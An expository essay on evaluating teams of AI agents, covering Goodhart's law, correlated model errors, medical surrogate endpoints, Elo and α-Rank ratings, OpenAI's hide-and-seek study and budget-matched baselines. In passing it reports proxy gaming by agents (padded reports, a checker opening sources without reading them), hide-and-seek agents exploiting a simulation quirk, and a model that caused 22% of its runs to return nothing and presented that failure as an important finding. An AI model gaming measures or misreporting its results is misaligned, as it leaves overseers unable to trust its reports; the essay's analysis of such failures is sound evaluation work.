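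El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of a measure's error determines how badly over-optimizing the measure turns out. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of quality. That assumption is often doubtful for agents, because a design that produces poor reports may also be more likely to pad them.

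As a precaution, the council could choose at random among the ten highest-scoring designs instead of taking the top one. This lowers the expected quality from 1.77 to about 1.2 if the scores are honest, but raises it from 0 to about 1.1 if one of the 100 designs is padded. Whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely gaming is, and reading a few reports from the top-scoring design may be an easier way to check for it.

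### When agents agree

Agreement is an attractive proxy for correctness because it requires no answer key. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84.

If the five agents share all their errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

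Unanimity can mislead even more. Five independent agents would all give the same answer only about 17% of the time, and when they did, they would be right 98.6% of the time. Five agents with identical errors always agree but are right only 70% of the time. Without some known answers, an evaluator who sees constant agreement cannot tell whether the agents are highly accurate or just make the same errors.

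Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

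Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. But the reason voters err together hardly matters to someone who wants to rely on their vote. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

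*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, because nobody would have known which model was best without an answer key. Still, the results rule out treating agreement among many models as near-certain evidence that an answer is right.

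Agreement is even weaker evidence when agents have discussed their answers. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that collaborating agents tend to settle too early on the same ideas. On 23 hard mathematical problems, independent agents solved 35%, while a system that deliberately explored alternatives and then had a team check the promising answers solved 78%. An evaluator who wants to use agreement should therefore record each agent's answer before it sees the others'. The checker in the report team raises the same difficulty. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts the wrong answers it would have given. A low number of rejected passages may therefore only mean that the checker and the researcher make the same mistakes.

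### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with proxies for much longer. Waiting for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that is available sooner. Because of a famous failure, they no longer accept a surrogate merely because it correlates with survival.

After a heart attack, patients with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The investigators admitted only patients whose premature beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate measure, the number of premature beats, did improve. But they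 stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for ten months on average. In the final report, published in 1991, Echt and colleagues counted 63 deaths among patients on the drugs and 26 among those on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the first group and 16 in the second.

Premature beats did correlate with death, but the correlation came from patients whose beats were frequent or rare for natural reasons. It could not show what else a drug might do to the heart while suppressing the beats.

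In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, gives his definition: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually break this into four criteria. The treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the true outcome, the surrogate predicts the true outcome, and the surrogate accounts for the treatment's entire effect on that outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the last two are

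P(T | S) ≠ P(T) and P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The equation means that among patients with the same surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had would not help predict the outcome. (Prentice worked with death rates over time, but the idea is the same.) Correlation satisfies only the first of the two conditions. The drugs in CAST violated the second because they raised the risk of death by some route other than premature beats.

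*Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* applies the criteria to a trial in patients with a cancer of the upper throat. The researchers asked whether relapse or death within two or three years could replace survival at five years. These early events strongly predicted five-year survival. The treatment had no significant further effect either among patients who had an early event or among those who did not. This supports the surrogate, but the trial may have had too few patients to detect a small remaining effect.

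*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's standard as very high and probably unrealistic, because it requires the surrogate to capture the whole effect. For most decisions about agents, capturing most of the effect would be enough. But an evaluator still needs some way to check whether a new design changes quality in a way the proxy doesn't capture.

### Testing a proxy for a group of agents

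Suppose the council wants to use the share of cited sources that the checker opened as a proxy for whether a report is sound. Under the present design, half of the reports have a high share. Specialists find 90% of those sound and 60% of the rest, or 75% overall. The council then tells the checker to open every source, and 90% of reports now have a high share. If the proxy captured everything that mattered, 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87% of reports would be sound.

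But the checker may now open pages without reading them properly. If only 70% of the high-share reports are sound under the new design, while the others stay at 60%, the overall share of sound reports is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 69%. The proxy has risen from 50% to 90%, but a smaller share of reports is sound. High-share reports are still better than the others within each design, so a correlation calculated from either design alone would look reassuring.

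Specialists can detect the problem by comparing reports from both designs that have the same proxy score, which applies Prentice's last criterion. They should grade a random sample from each design without knowing which design produced each report. The designs should differ in the ways the council is deciding between, such as whether to add a second checker, and those with higher proxy scores should turn out to produce better reports. The same graded sample can later help correct the proxy scores statistically.

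The specialists should also grade the version with the highest proxy score, however good the proxy looked on ordinary reports, because large errors are most likely among the highest scores. To test the proxy deliberately, an evaluator can instruct one version of the team to raise it by any means, then check whether the specialists' grades rise too. If they don't, the proxy may still help flag problems, but nobody should use it to choose or train agents. The CAST drugs caused harm that the surrogate didn't measure, so the graders also need to look for harm that the proxy can't detect, such as a report quoting a confidential document.

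When a proxy passes a test, the result applies only to the conditions tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the unfavorable CAST result to heart conditions that the trial never covered, and a favorable result calls for the same caution. A new model, a different sort of question or a much larger team is a reason to test again.

The research group Epoch AI has a simple measure of AI models and one that takes more work. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Its staff also give models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grade the results by hand against the requirements they would set a colleague. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements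 on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 respectively (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The two models with close index scores got equal grades in that round, but the index could not show that both fell short of what the staff expected. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Someone who chose the top model by index score alone could still have received work that wasn't good enough.

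The index may still track progress well across many models, since a handful of tasks from one employer is not enough to discredit it. But a single number can hide differences that matter to a particular user. Lee's breakdown put GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167, so a software company would have done better to look only at the software engineering score.

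Hand grading also caught failures that a count of finished tasks would have missed. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it studied. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, since a person has to find and fix the faults. They also concede that hand grading takes more work than a standard benchmark.

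All of these tests evaluated individual models. An index of what models can do alone is probably an even weaker guide to how a team of them will perform, as the maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues suggest.

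## What can agents' results against each other show?

To test a proxy, an evaluator needs at least a few results that specialists have graded. Without them, the evaluator can still set agents against each other and record which one wins. This shows which agent did better, but not whether either did well. For example, two trading agents can compete in the same market, or two versions of the report team can answer the same question while a reader picks the better report. Google's Co-Scientist compares its own research hypotheses this way.

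### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess. It gives each player a number R and predicts that A will beat B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Suppose version A of the report team has a rating of 1600 and version B has 1500. The exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, so A's predicted chance of winning, P, is 1 / (1 + 0.56) ≈ 64%. After each contest, A's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a fixed step, often 32. A gains 32 × 0.36 ≈ 12 points for a win but drops 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20 points for a loss, because losing to a weaker opponent is less expected. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

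Many recent contests use the Bradley–Terry model, which is based on the same formula but fits all the results at once. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it to rate 39 language models on 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 361. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Carbon's 63-point lead implies that it would beat Argon about 59% of the time, and its lead over the lowest-rated model, GPT-6 Luna at 78 points, implies that it would win 88% of the time.

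Contests on this scale are expensive. The researchers' scheduler stops requesting matches between two models as it becomes clear which is stronger. This cut the cost from an estimated $3.8 million to $1.4 million. The researchers also replayed an earlier chess tournament in which every model had played every other. The scheduler found the same top five models every time with 24% of the games.

### Cycles

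Elo assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will beat C even more reliably. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If each player meets the other two once, it wins 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 match on average, and equal ratings predict the same total, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. All three players therefore get the same rating. This gives the correct average win rate for each player, but it also predicts a 50% chance of winning every match, which is wrong by 40 percentage points.

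Real programs can beat each other in a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues compared three Go programs: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, here called A and B. A beat B in 70% of games, B won essentially all its games against Zen, and Zen beat A in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles, gave the right favourite in all three.

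A cycle can also arise by chance when agents play too few matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had eight language models play Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to eliminate the villagers. The results of all 31,472 games contained no cycles. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples from these games, each as large as the full set and with repeats allowed, and found an average of 0.047 cycles per sample, so chance seldom produces a cycle when there are this many games. Chance can produce one more easily in a small contest, so an evaluator who finds a cycle there should run more matches between those agents before drawing conclusions from it.

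Even without cycles, an overall rating can hide differences between models, as Epoch AI's index did. In an early release of Plomecka and colleagues' ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall ratings, 247 and 243. But when the two played each other, Opus 5 came out ahead in board games other than chess, while Sol won 118 of 200 poker matches.

### Copies of a player

Adding a copy of C to the cycle of A, B and C changes the other players' ratings. B now has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to. If everyone plays everyone equally often, B wins 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9 of every three matches and A wins 1.1. The fitted ratings are +72 for B, −72 for A and 0 for both copies of C. The formula then predicts that B beats A about 70% of the time, although A still wins 90% of their matches. As more copies of C are added, the ratings of B and A approach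 +382 and −382, the ratings they would have if they played only C.

This can happen without anyone adding copies on purpose, because companies release families of similar models and researchers often test several versions of their own agent. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in its preliminary experiments, the Elo ratings of unchanged agents could vary significantly when the other agents changed. Ratings from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the tournaments were identical. *Not Yet* (2026), which describes tournaments between people and language models in a game of dividing limited resources, controlled for the mix of entrants in one tournament by including as many strategies from models as from humans.

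Repeated questions have a similar effect. On the website Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers, so a skill that many prompts require has more influence on the ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. The models came to specialise in skills that were over-represented in the initial prompts. Real developers also care about other things, so the simulation shows the direction of the incentive but not how strongly they follow it.

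### Nash averaging and α-Rank

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with copies. Suppose two coaches each choose how often to send out A, B and C, and each wants the best odds of winning. If one coach sends A too often, the other can take advantage by sending C. The only safe choice in the cycle is to send each player a third of the time. Nash averaging scores each player by its average log-odds of winning against that mixture, so all three score 0. When a second C joins, each copy of C gets a sixth of the mixture, and all four players score 0.

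Those equal scores correctly show that no player is best overall, but not that A usually beats B. Someone who expects to face B needs the table of head-to-head results. Nash averaging can also be unstable. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change in the results moves one player from a tie with the leader to a score implying an 18% chance of beating it, because the safe mixture suddenly shrinks to one player. The evaluator also gives up control over which opponents or tasks count most. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that the method may assess agents on only a few tasks even when data on many are available.

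Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, took a different approach, borrowed from evolution. Imagine a population in which everyone uses the same agent until one member tries another. The newcomer either spreads through the population or dies out. As *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives the formula, it spreads with probability

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ)),

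where Δ is the newcomer's advantage in payoff, m is the size of the population and α sets how strongly payoffs affect what spreads. If αΔ = 2 and m = 10, the newcomer takes over with a probability of 86%. With an equally large disadvantage, its chance is about 1 in 76 million. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run. In the cycle, C displaces A, B displaces C and A displaces B, so each gets a third.

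α-Rank handles cycles well, but copies still affect it. If newcomers try each alternative equally often, adding a second C means that A has two rivals that can displace it, so the population abandons A twice as fast. A's share falls to 20% and B's rises to 40%, while each copy of C gets 20%.

The work needed to rank agents depends on the number of roles. *OpenSpiel* (2019) notes that α-Rank is practical to compute in general games, unlike rankings that rely on Nash equilibria. But *α^α-Rank* (2019) explains that the calculation covers every joint combination of strategies. With five roles and ten candidate agents for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and each must be evaluated.

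### Ratings and contests since 2025

Nash averaging works only for two-sided contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method that ignores copies in games with any number of players, whether or not their interests conflict. It finds the most stable pattern of joint play, then scores each agent by how much a player would lose on average by switching to it. The researchers applied it to 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, and four models tied for first place because each was especially good at something different. The tie is a reasonable description of the evidence, but a buyer who can afford only one model still has to decide which tasks matter.

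Rating methods can also rank the same agents differently because they define "best" differently. Suppose five readers rank reports by three teams. Two readers rank A first, B second and C third, while the other three rank C first, A second and B third. C beats each rival by three votes to two, but Elo puts A first because A wins seven of its ten pairwise comparisons and C wins only six. This example comes from *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), which presents a method that puts C first. Most readers like C best, but two of the five like it least, so the council must decide whether to please a majority or avoid bad reports.

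Agents now compete in settings closer to ordinary work. In *CodeClash* (2025), models compete in 15-round programming tournaments. More than 98% of the pairwise orderings stayed the same when the results were resampled, so luck had little effect on the ranking, but a stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) held contests in a field without checkable answers and supplemented Elo with α-Rank, because Elo cannot represent cycles. Neither rating method can correct a judge who consistently prefers the worse answer.

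Agents' ranking can also depend on how winning is measured. In the poker contest run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Grok 4 came third of ten models by the amount it won per hand, although it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. A few very large victories made up for its narrow defeats.

These ratings alone cannot show whether the agents are improving as a group, because the differences in rating stay the same if every agent improves at the same rate. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues partly solved this for chess by also matching their models against Stockfish, a chess program, at several fixed skill levels. Most tasks have no such fixed standard, which was one difficulty in a well-known study of agents playing hide-and-seek.

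### OpenAI's hide-and-seek study

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents by trial and error in a world with movable boxes, ramps and fixed walls. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

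After the preparation period, each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and each seeker received the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the play area. Nothing rewarded them for touching a box or a ramp, yet they went through six phases of strategy.

| Phase | New behaviour | Approximate games played |
|---|---|---|
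| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders move boxes together and lock them to make a shelter | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelter | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
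| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later, no count given |

The counts are rough, and elsewhere the paper gives 132.3 million games for ramp defence. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. Box surfing surprised them because it relied on a quirk of the simulation that let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

The reward was a poor guide to this progress. When both teams improve, their gains can cancel out, so a flat reward may mean steady improvement or none. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against box surfing. The researchers think this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

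Baker and colleagues considered Elo more reliable for showing whether agents were improving on earlier versions. But a higher rating doesn't show whether an agent has found a new strategy or become better at an old one. A seeker could gain the same number of points by running faster as by learning to use ramps.

The researchers also recorded how far agents moved objects and how many they locked. These counts changed along with several of the phases. For example, hiders moved and locked more boxes during preparation once they had learned to build forts. But the distance a ramp travels does not show whether an agent moved it towards the shelter or away from it, and box surfing increased box movement only slightly. Choosing informative counts also required knowing which behaviour to look for, and would be harder in a more complicated world.

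### Five tests of transfer

To address this, the researchers tested whether playing hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything that helped with other tasks. They trained the agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that had no earlier training and with agents that had learned to explore by earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Test | Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
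|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Object Counting | Predict how many of six hidden boxes went left or right | Slightly worse than exploration training |
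| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as no earlier training, but slower learning |

Hide-and-seek training therefore helped modestly on three of the five tests. The shelter result is the most surprising, because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. If so, an agent with a poor transfer score may still have the skill, but further training failed to bring it out.

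The scores did not rise consistently from phase to phase. On Lock and Return, agents from the last phase did 20% better than agents from the first. On Object Counting, agents from the first phase did best and later ones lost the ability. On the two building tasks, agents from before any tool use did about as well as those from later phases. No one could have reconstructed the six phases from these scores alone.

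All five tests used a single agent, with zeros in place of the information it would normally receive about other hiders. They therefore measured what one agent could reuse, not the skill of the group, and a group could divide its work very well without scoring any higher. Yet the study had found evidence of teamwork. When defending against box surfing, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

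Another experiment in the paper's appendix came closer to testing the group. The researchers put trained agents, without further training, into games with four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps instead of two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually. Some decline was inevitable because a larger team has more members to hide, so the teams seem to have coped fairly well. But all the agents ran the same trained network, so no hider had to work with an unfamiliar partner.

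### New games and unfamiliar partners

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a much larger scale in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They had language models write search algorithms for playing games, then tested the algorithms on games held back from development and on newly generated ones. Across more than 400 games and with equal computing budgets, the algorithm they studied most closely ranked first in all four groups of tests. They had picked it as the most consistent of several, so selection probably explains part of its lead. The algorithms did not need retraining for each new game, which avoids one problem with the hide-and-seek tests. But this study, too, measured how well a method for playing games transfers, not whether a team can still cooperate when its circumstances change.

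Working with unfamiliar partners is a more direct test of cooperation. The two team games in Plomecka and colleagues' ranking do not test this, because each team consists of copies of the same model. In the word game, one player gives clues and its partner guesses. A model could do well because its copy makes the same associations, but do badly with other partners.

The Werewolf contest comes closer, since its teams mix different models. A villager has to persuade players built by other companies without knowing which of them are werewolves. Under the standard rules, villagers won 73% of trial games in which one model played every role, so the researchers had to separate a model's skill from the luck of its role. They changed the rules to bring the villagers' win rate down to 57%, then estimated each model's contribution in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, lowered its team's chances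 when it played the seer, who learns other players' identities and has to convince the village without attracting suspicion.

The council could try something similar by replacing the report team's researcher with one built on another company's model. If the reports get worse, the team may have relied on habits that its members shared, or the new researcher may just be less capable. Having each researcher draft the same reports alone would help distinguish these explanations.

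## Does the gain come from the agents working together?

A team of agents usually makes more model calls than one agent working alone, and extra calls can improve results even when the agents never communicate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) describes a debate experiment in which five copies of a model answered questions, read one another's answers and could revise their own. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote over the five copies' answers before the debate 74.7%, and the debate itself 71.5%. The discussion therefore lost part of the gain that came from having five answers.

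### Baselines that separate coordination from computation

An evaluator can compare the report team with one agent that has the same budget. If the team uses 600,000 tokens per report, the single agent also gets 600,000 to plan, research and check its own draft. Another baseline pools the answers of several agents working independently, which shows how much the team gains from repeated attempts alone. The evaluator can also run an ablation, which is the same team with one part removed, such as the checker.

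Giving both sides the same number of agents doesn't make their budgets equal, because agents in a debate also have to read one another's messages. Suppose K agents answer in T rounds and read the others' latest messages before each new round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k = 6 + 3 = 9. The debate should therefore face a vote among nine independent answers, although it has only three agents.

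Budgets can rarely match in every respect, since tokens, money and time do not rise together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that doesn't require an exact match. A claim that coordination helped requires the team to beat a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. A baseline that did equally well with no more of that resource than the team is enough to reject the claim. The vote in the debate experiment was such a baseline, because it reused the debaters' opening answers and skipped the debate.

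The choice of baseline changes many published results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies that covered 516 multi-agent configurations. In 123 comparisons a team beat a single pass by one agent, but 53 of those leads disappeared against a baseline that pooled several attempts. Against pooled or budget-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams sceptically, so this average doesn't describe multi-agent systems in general.

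A team may also have more information than its baseline. If the report team can open 200 web pages and the single agent 50, the team's reports may be better only because it read more. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) controlled for this by giving five arrangements of agents the same model and tools, with web search switched off. The agents forecast 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between two arrangements remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, which suggests that 100 questions are too few to distinguish similar designs.

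Even when communicating agents beat independent ones in a fair comparison, they may not have used what they told each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, different clues to a puzzle, along with shared clues that favoured a wrong answer. The copies found the right answer 18.2% of the time by debating, while a vote among 30 independent answers, using almost the same number of tokens, found it 1.0% of the time. When he replaced the debaters' messages with messages about other puzzles, accuracy rose to 24.8%, although this version used 48% more tokens. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, and one agent with all the clues scored 92.5%. The debaters had evidently gained nothing from the content of the messages.

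Stronger models may share clues better, but the same test would work for the report team. An evaluator could give the researcher the checker's comments on a different report. If the final reports are just as good, the gain may come only from the researcher having a second attempt.

### Using these baselines when readers can only compare reports

These comparisons can all be made without a numerical score. Suppose the team and a single agent with the same budget each answer the same 40 questions from the council. For each question, a reader sees the two reports in random order, without knowing who wrote them, and picks the better one. If the reader prefers the team's report 28 times, the team's win rate is 70%. This is evidence that splitting the work among agents helped, if both sides had the same sources.

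Reports are harder to pool because they can't be combined by majority vote. For free-form work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends having several agents work independently, then using one more model call to produce a final result from all of theirs. The council could have three researchers draft the report separately and a last call merge the drafts, using the same total tokens as the team. If the team beats a single draft but only ties with the merged one, its gain can't be credited to the messages its agents exchanged.

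The evaluator could instead ask a person to pick the best of the three drafts. A different person should then compare that draft with the team's report, because otherwise the same reader's tastes would influence both steps and favour the baseline. The time spent choosing also counts towards the resources the baseline uses.

In an ablation, readers compare reports from the full team with reports from the team without a checker. The planner and researcher should get the checker's share of tokens if the aim is to learn whether checking is a good use of them, but not if the council only wants to know what it would lose by switching the checker off to save money. Either way, a win rate measures how often readers prefer the full team's reports, not how much better those reports are. If the full team wins 70% of comparisons but costs three times as much, the council still has to decide whether the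 better reports are worth the money.

### When sharing progress beats trying again

In theory, agents that all have the same evidence should gain little from working together, because their messages can pass on or lose what is in the evidence but can't add to it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used this argument to predict that one agent would make better use of a fixed number of reasoning tokens than a team. They tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts, and single agents matched or beat the teams. But the argument depends on the assumption that an agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, and they expect teams to catch up where a single agent handles a long context badly or where more computing is available.

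Long searches are different because an agent has to discover things that were not in its instructions. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with the best result from the same number of independent agents. The agents, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no roles or leader and communicated through shared files. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to work out, teams of five solved 8.0% of games in full, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. In one game, 64 single attempts all failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose a model that could not solve this benchmark easily, as newer models now can.

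The team of five used nearly twice as many tokens as the five independent agents, so the extra tokens could have explained its gain. The researchers calculated that it would take 33 independent agents to match the team, and that they would use 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. The gain therefore came from communication and not from extra tokens.

Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours for the first and two for the second. Working alone, each takes six hours. If A shares its result after an hour and B then completes the second stage, they finish in three hours. This saving depends on B being able to tell that A's result is worth building on. Park and colleagues' agents could check this because the games showed when they had completed a level.

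Without such feedback, the advantage disappeared. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in which agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is right, a single agent succeeded 52.5% of the time and a team of two 60.7%. At least one of two independent agents succeeded 62.4% of the time. Park and colleagues ran only a few trials of this, and the independent pair had a grader to pick out the working solution afterwards. Independent agents also did better on ARC-AGI-3 when budgets were small, because teams need time to make up for the effort spent coordinating.

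Zou (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, also found that teams' gains depended on checking. Teams that had learned how to divide their work averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, while their strongest member scored 48.8% alone. Giving that member as much computing as the team raised its score to 58.7%, so extra computing accounted for more than half of the 17.9-point gain. Picking a correct answer whenever any member had found one independently would have scored 59.0%, so the teams solved some problems that no member had solved alone. Across eight benchmarks, teams gained more where members were better at recognising correct reasoning once one of them had produced it (a rank correlation of 0.90).

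In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of twelve tasks. Once a team had reached its best size, however, using a larger budget to add another team worked better than using it to enlarge the existing one.

The report team resembles the Terminal-Bench agents more than the game players. Its checker can confirm that a source contains a figure, but the agents get no signal showing whether the whole argument has improved. So the council shouldn't assume that communication will help its team as much as it helps a team with a reliable score.

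### A comparison of 260 systems

Kim and colleagues made the broadest attempt to isolate the effect of coordination. They used the same prompts and tools for five arrangements of agents:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs a final step combined without comparing them
- a centralised team with an orchestrator that assigned work and reviewed it
- a decentralised team whose members debated
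- a hybrid team with an orchestrator and some direct messages between members

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks covering web browsing, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft and office work. They then added two benchmarks covering software engineering and command-line tasks, for which only eight of the models were still available. This gave 4 × 45 + 2 × 40 = 260 configurations.

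In financial analysis, centralised teams raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Independent agents, which didn't communicate, did 57% better than a single agent on the same tasks, so most of the gain came without any discussion. In Minecraft, independent agents did 70.0% worse than a single agent, and communication can't have caused that loss. Teams that did communicate did between 39% and 50% worse there. Across all six benchmarks and all the multi-agent arrangements, the average change was −0.3%.

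Kim and colleagues also matched computing budgets only partially. They matched reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, and the maximum number of iterations, but single agents took 7.2 turns on average and hybrid teams took 44.3. The two succeeded about equally often, in 46.6% and 45.2% of trials, but the hybrid teams had only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about five times as many tokens in total. The teams' losses are more convincing because they happened despite the extra tokens, but the evidence that the gains came from coordination is weaker.

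The paper also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of only about 1.2. The amplification factor didn't significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures. An orchestrator that reviews work may well stop some mistakes, but comparing 17.2 with 4.4 exaggerates the benefit to a user.

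Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, a finding reflected in the journal version's title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). A model of debate in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper suggests one possible reason. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. If agents start out 40% accurate, a round raises accuracy by 0.6 × 20% − 0.4 × 10% = 8 percentage points. If they start out 80% accurate, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 20% − 0.8 × 10% = −4 points. The break-even point here is 67% accuracy, but it depends on the rates of correction and spoiling.

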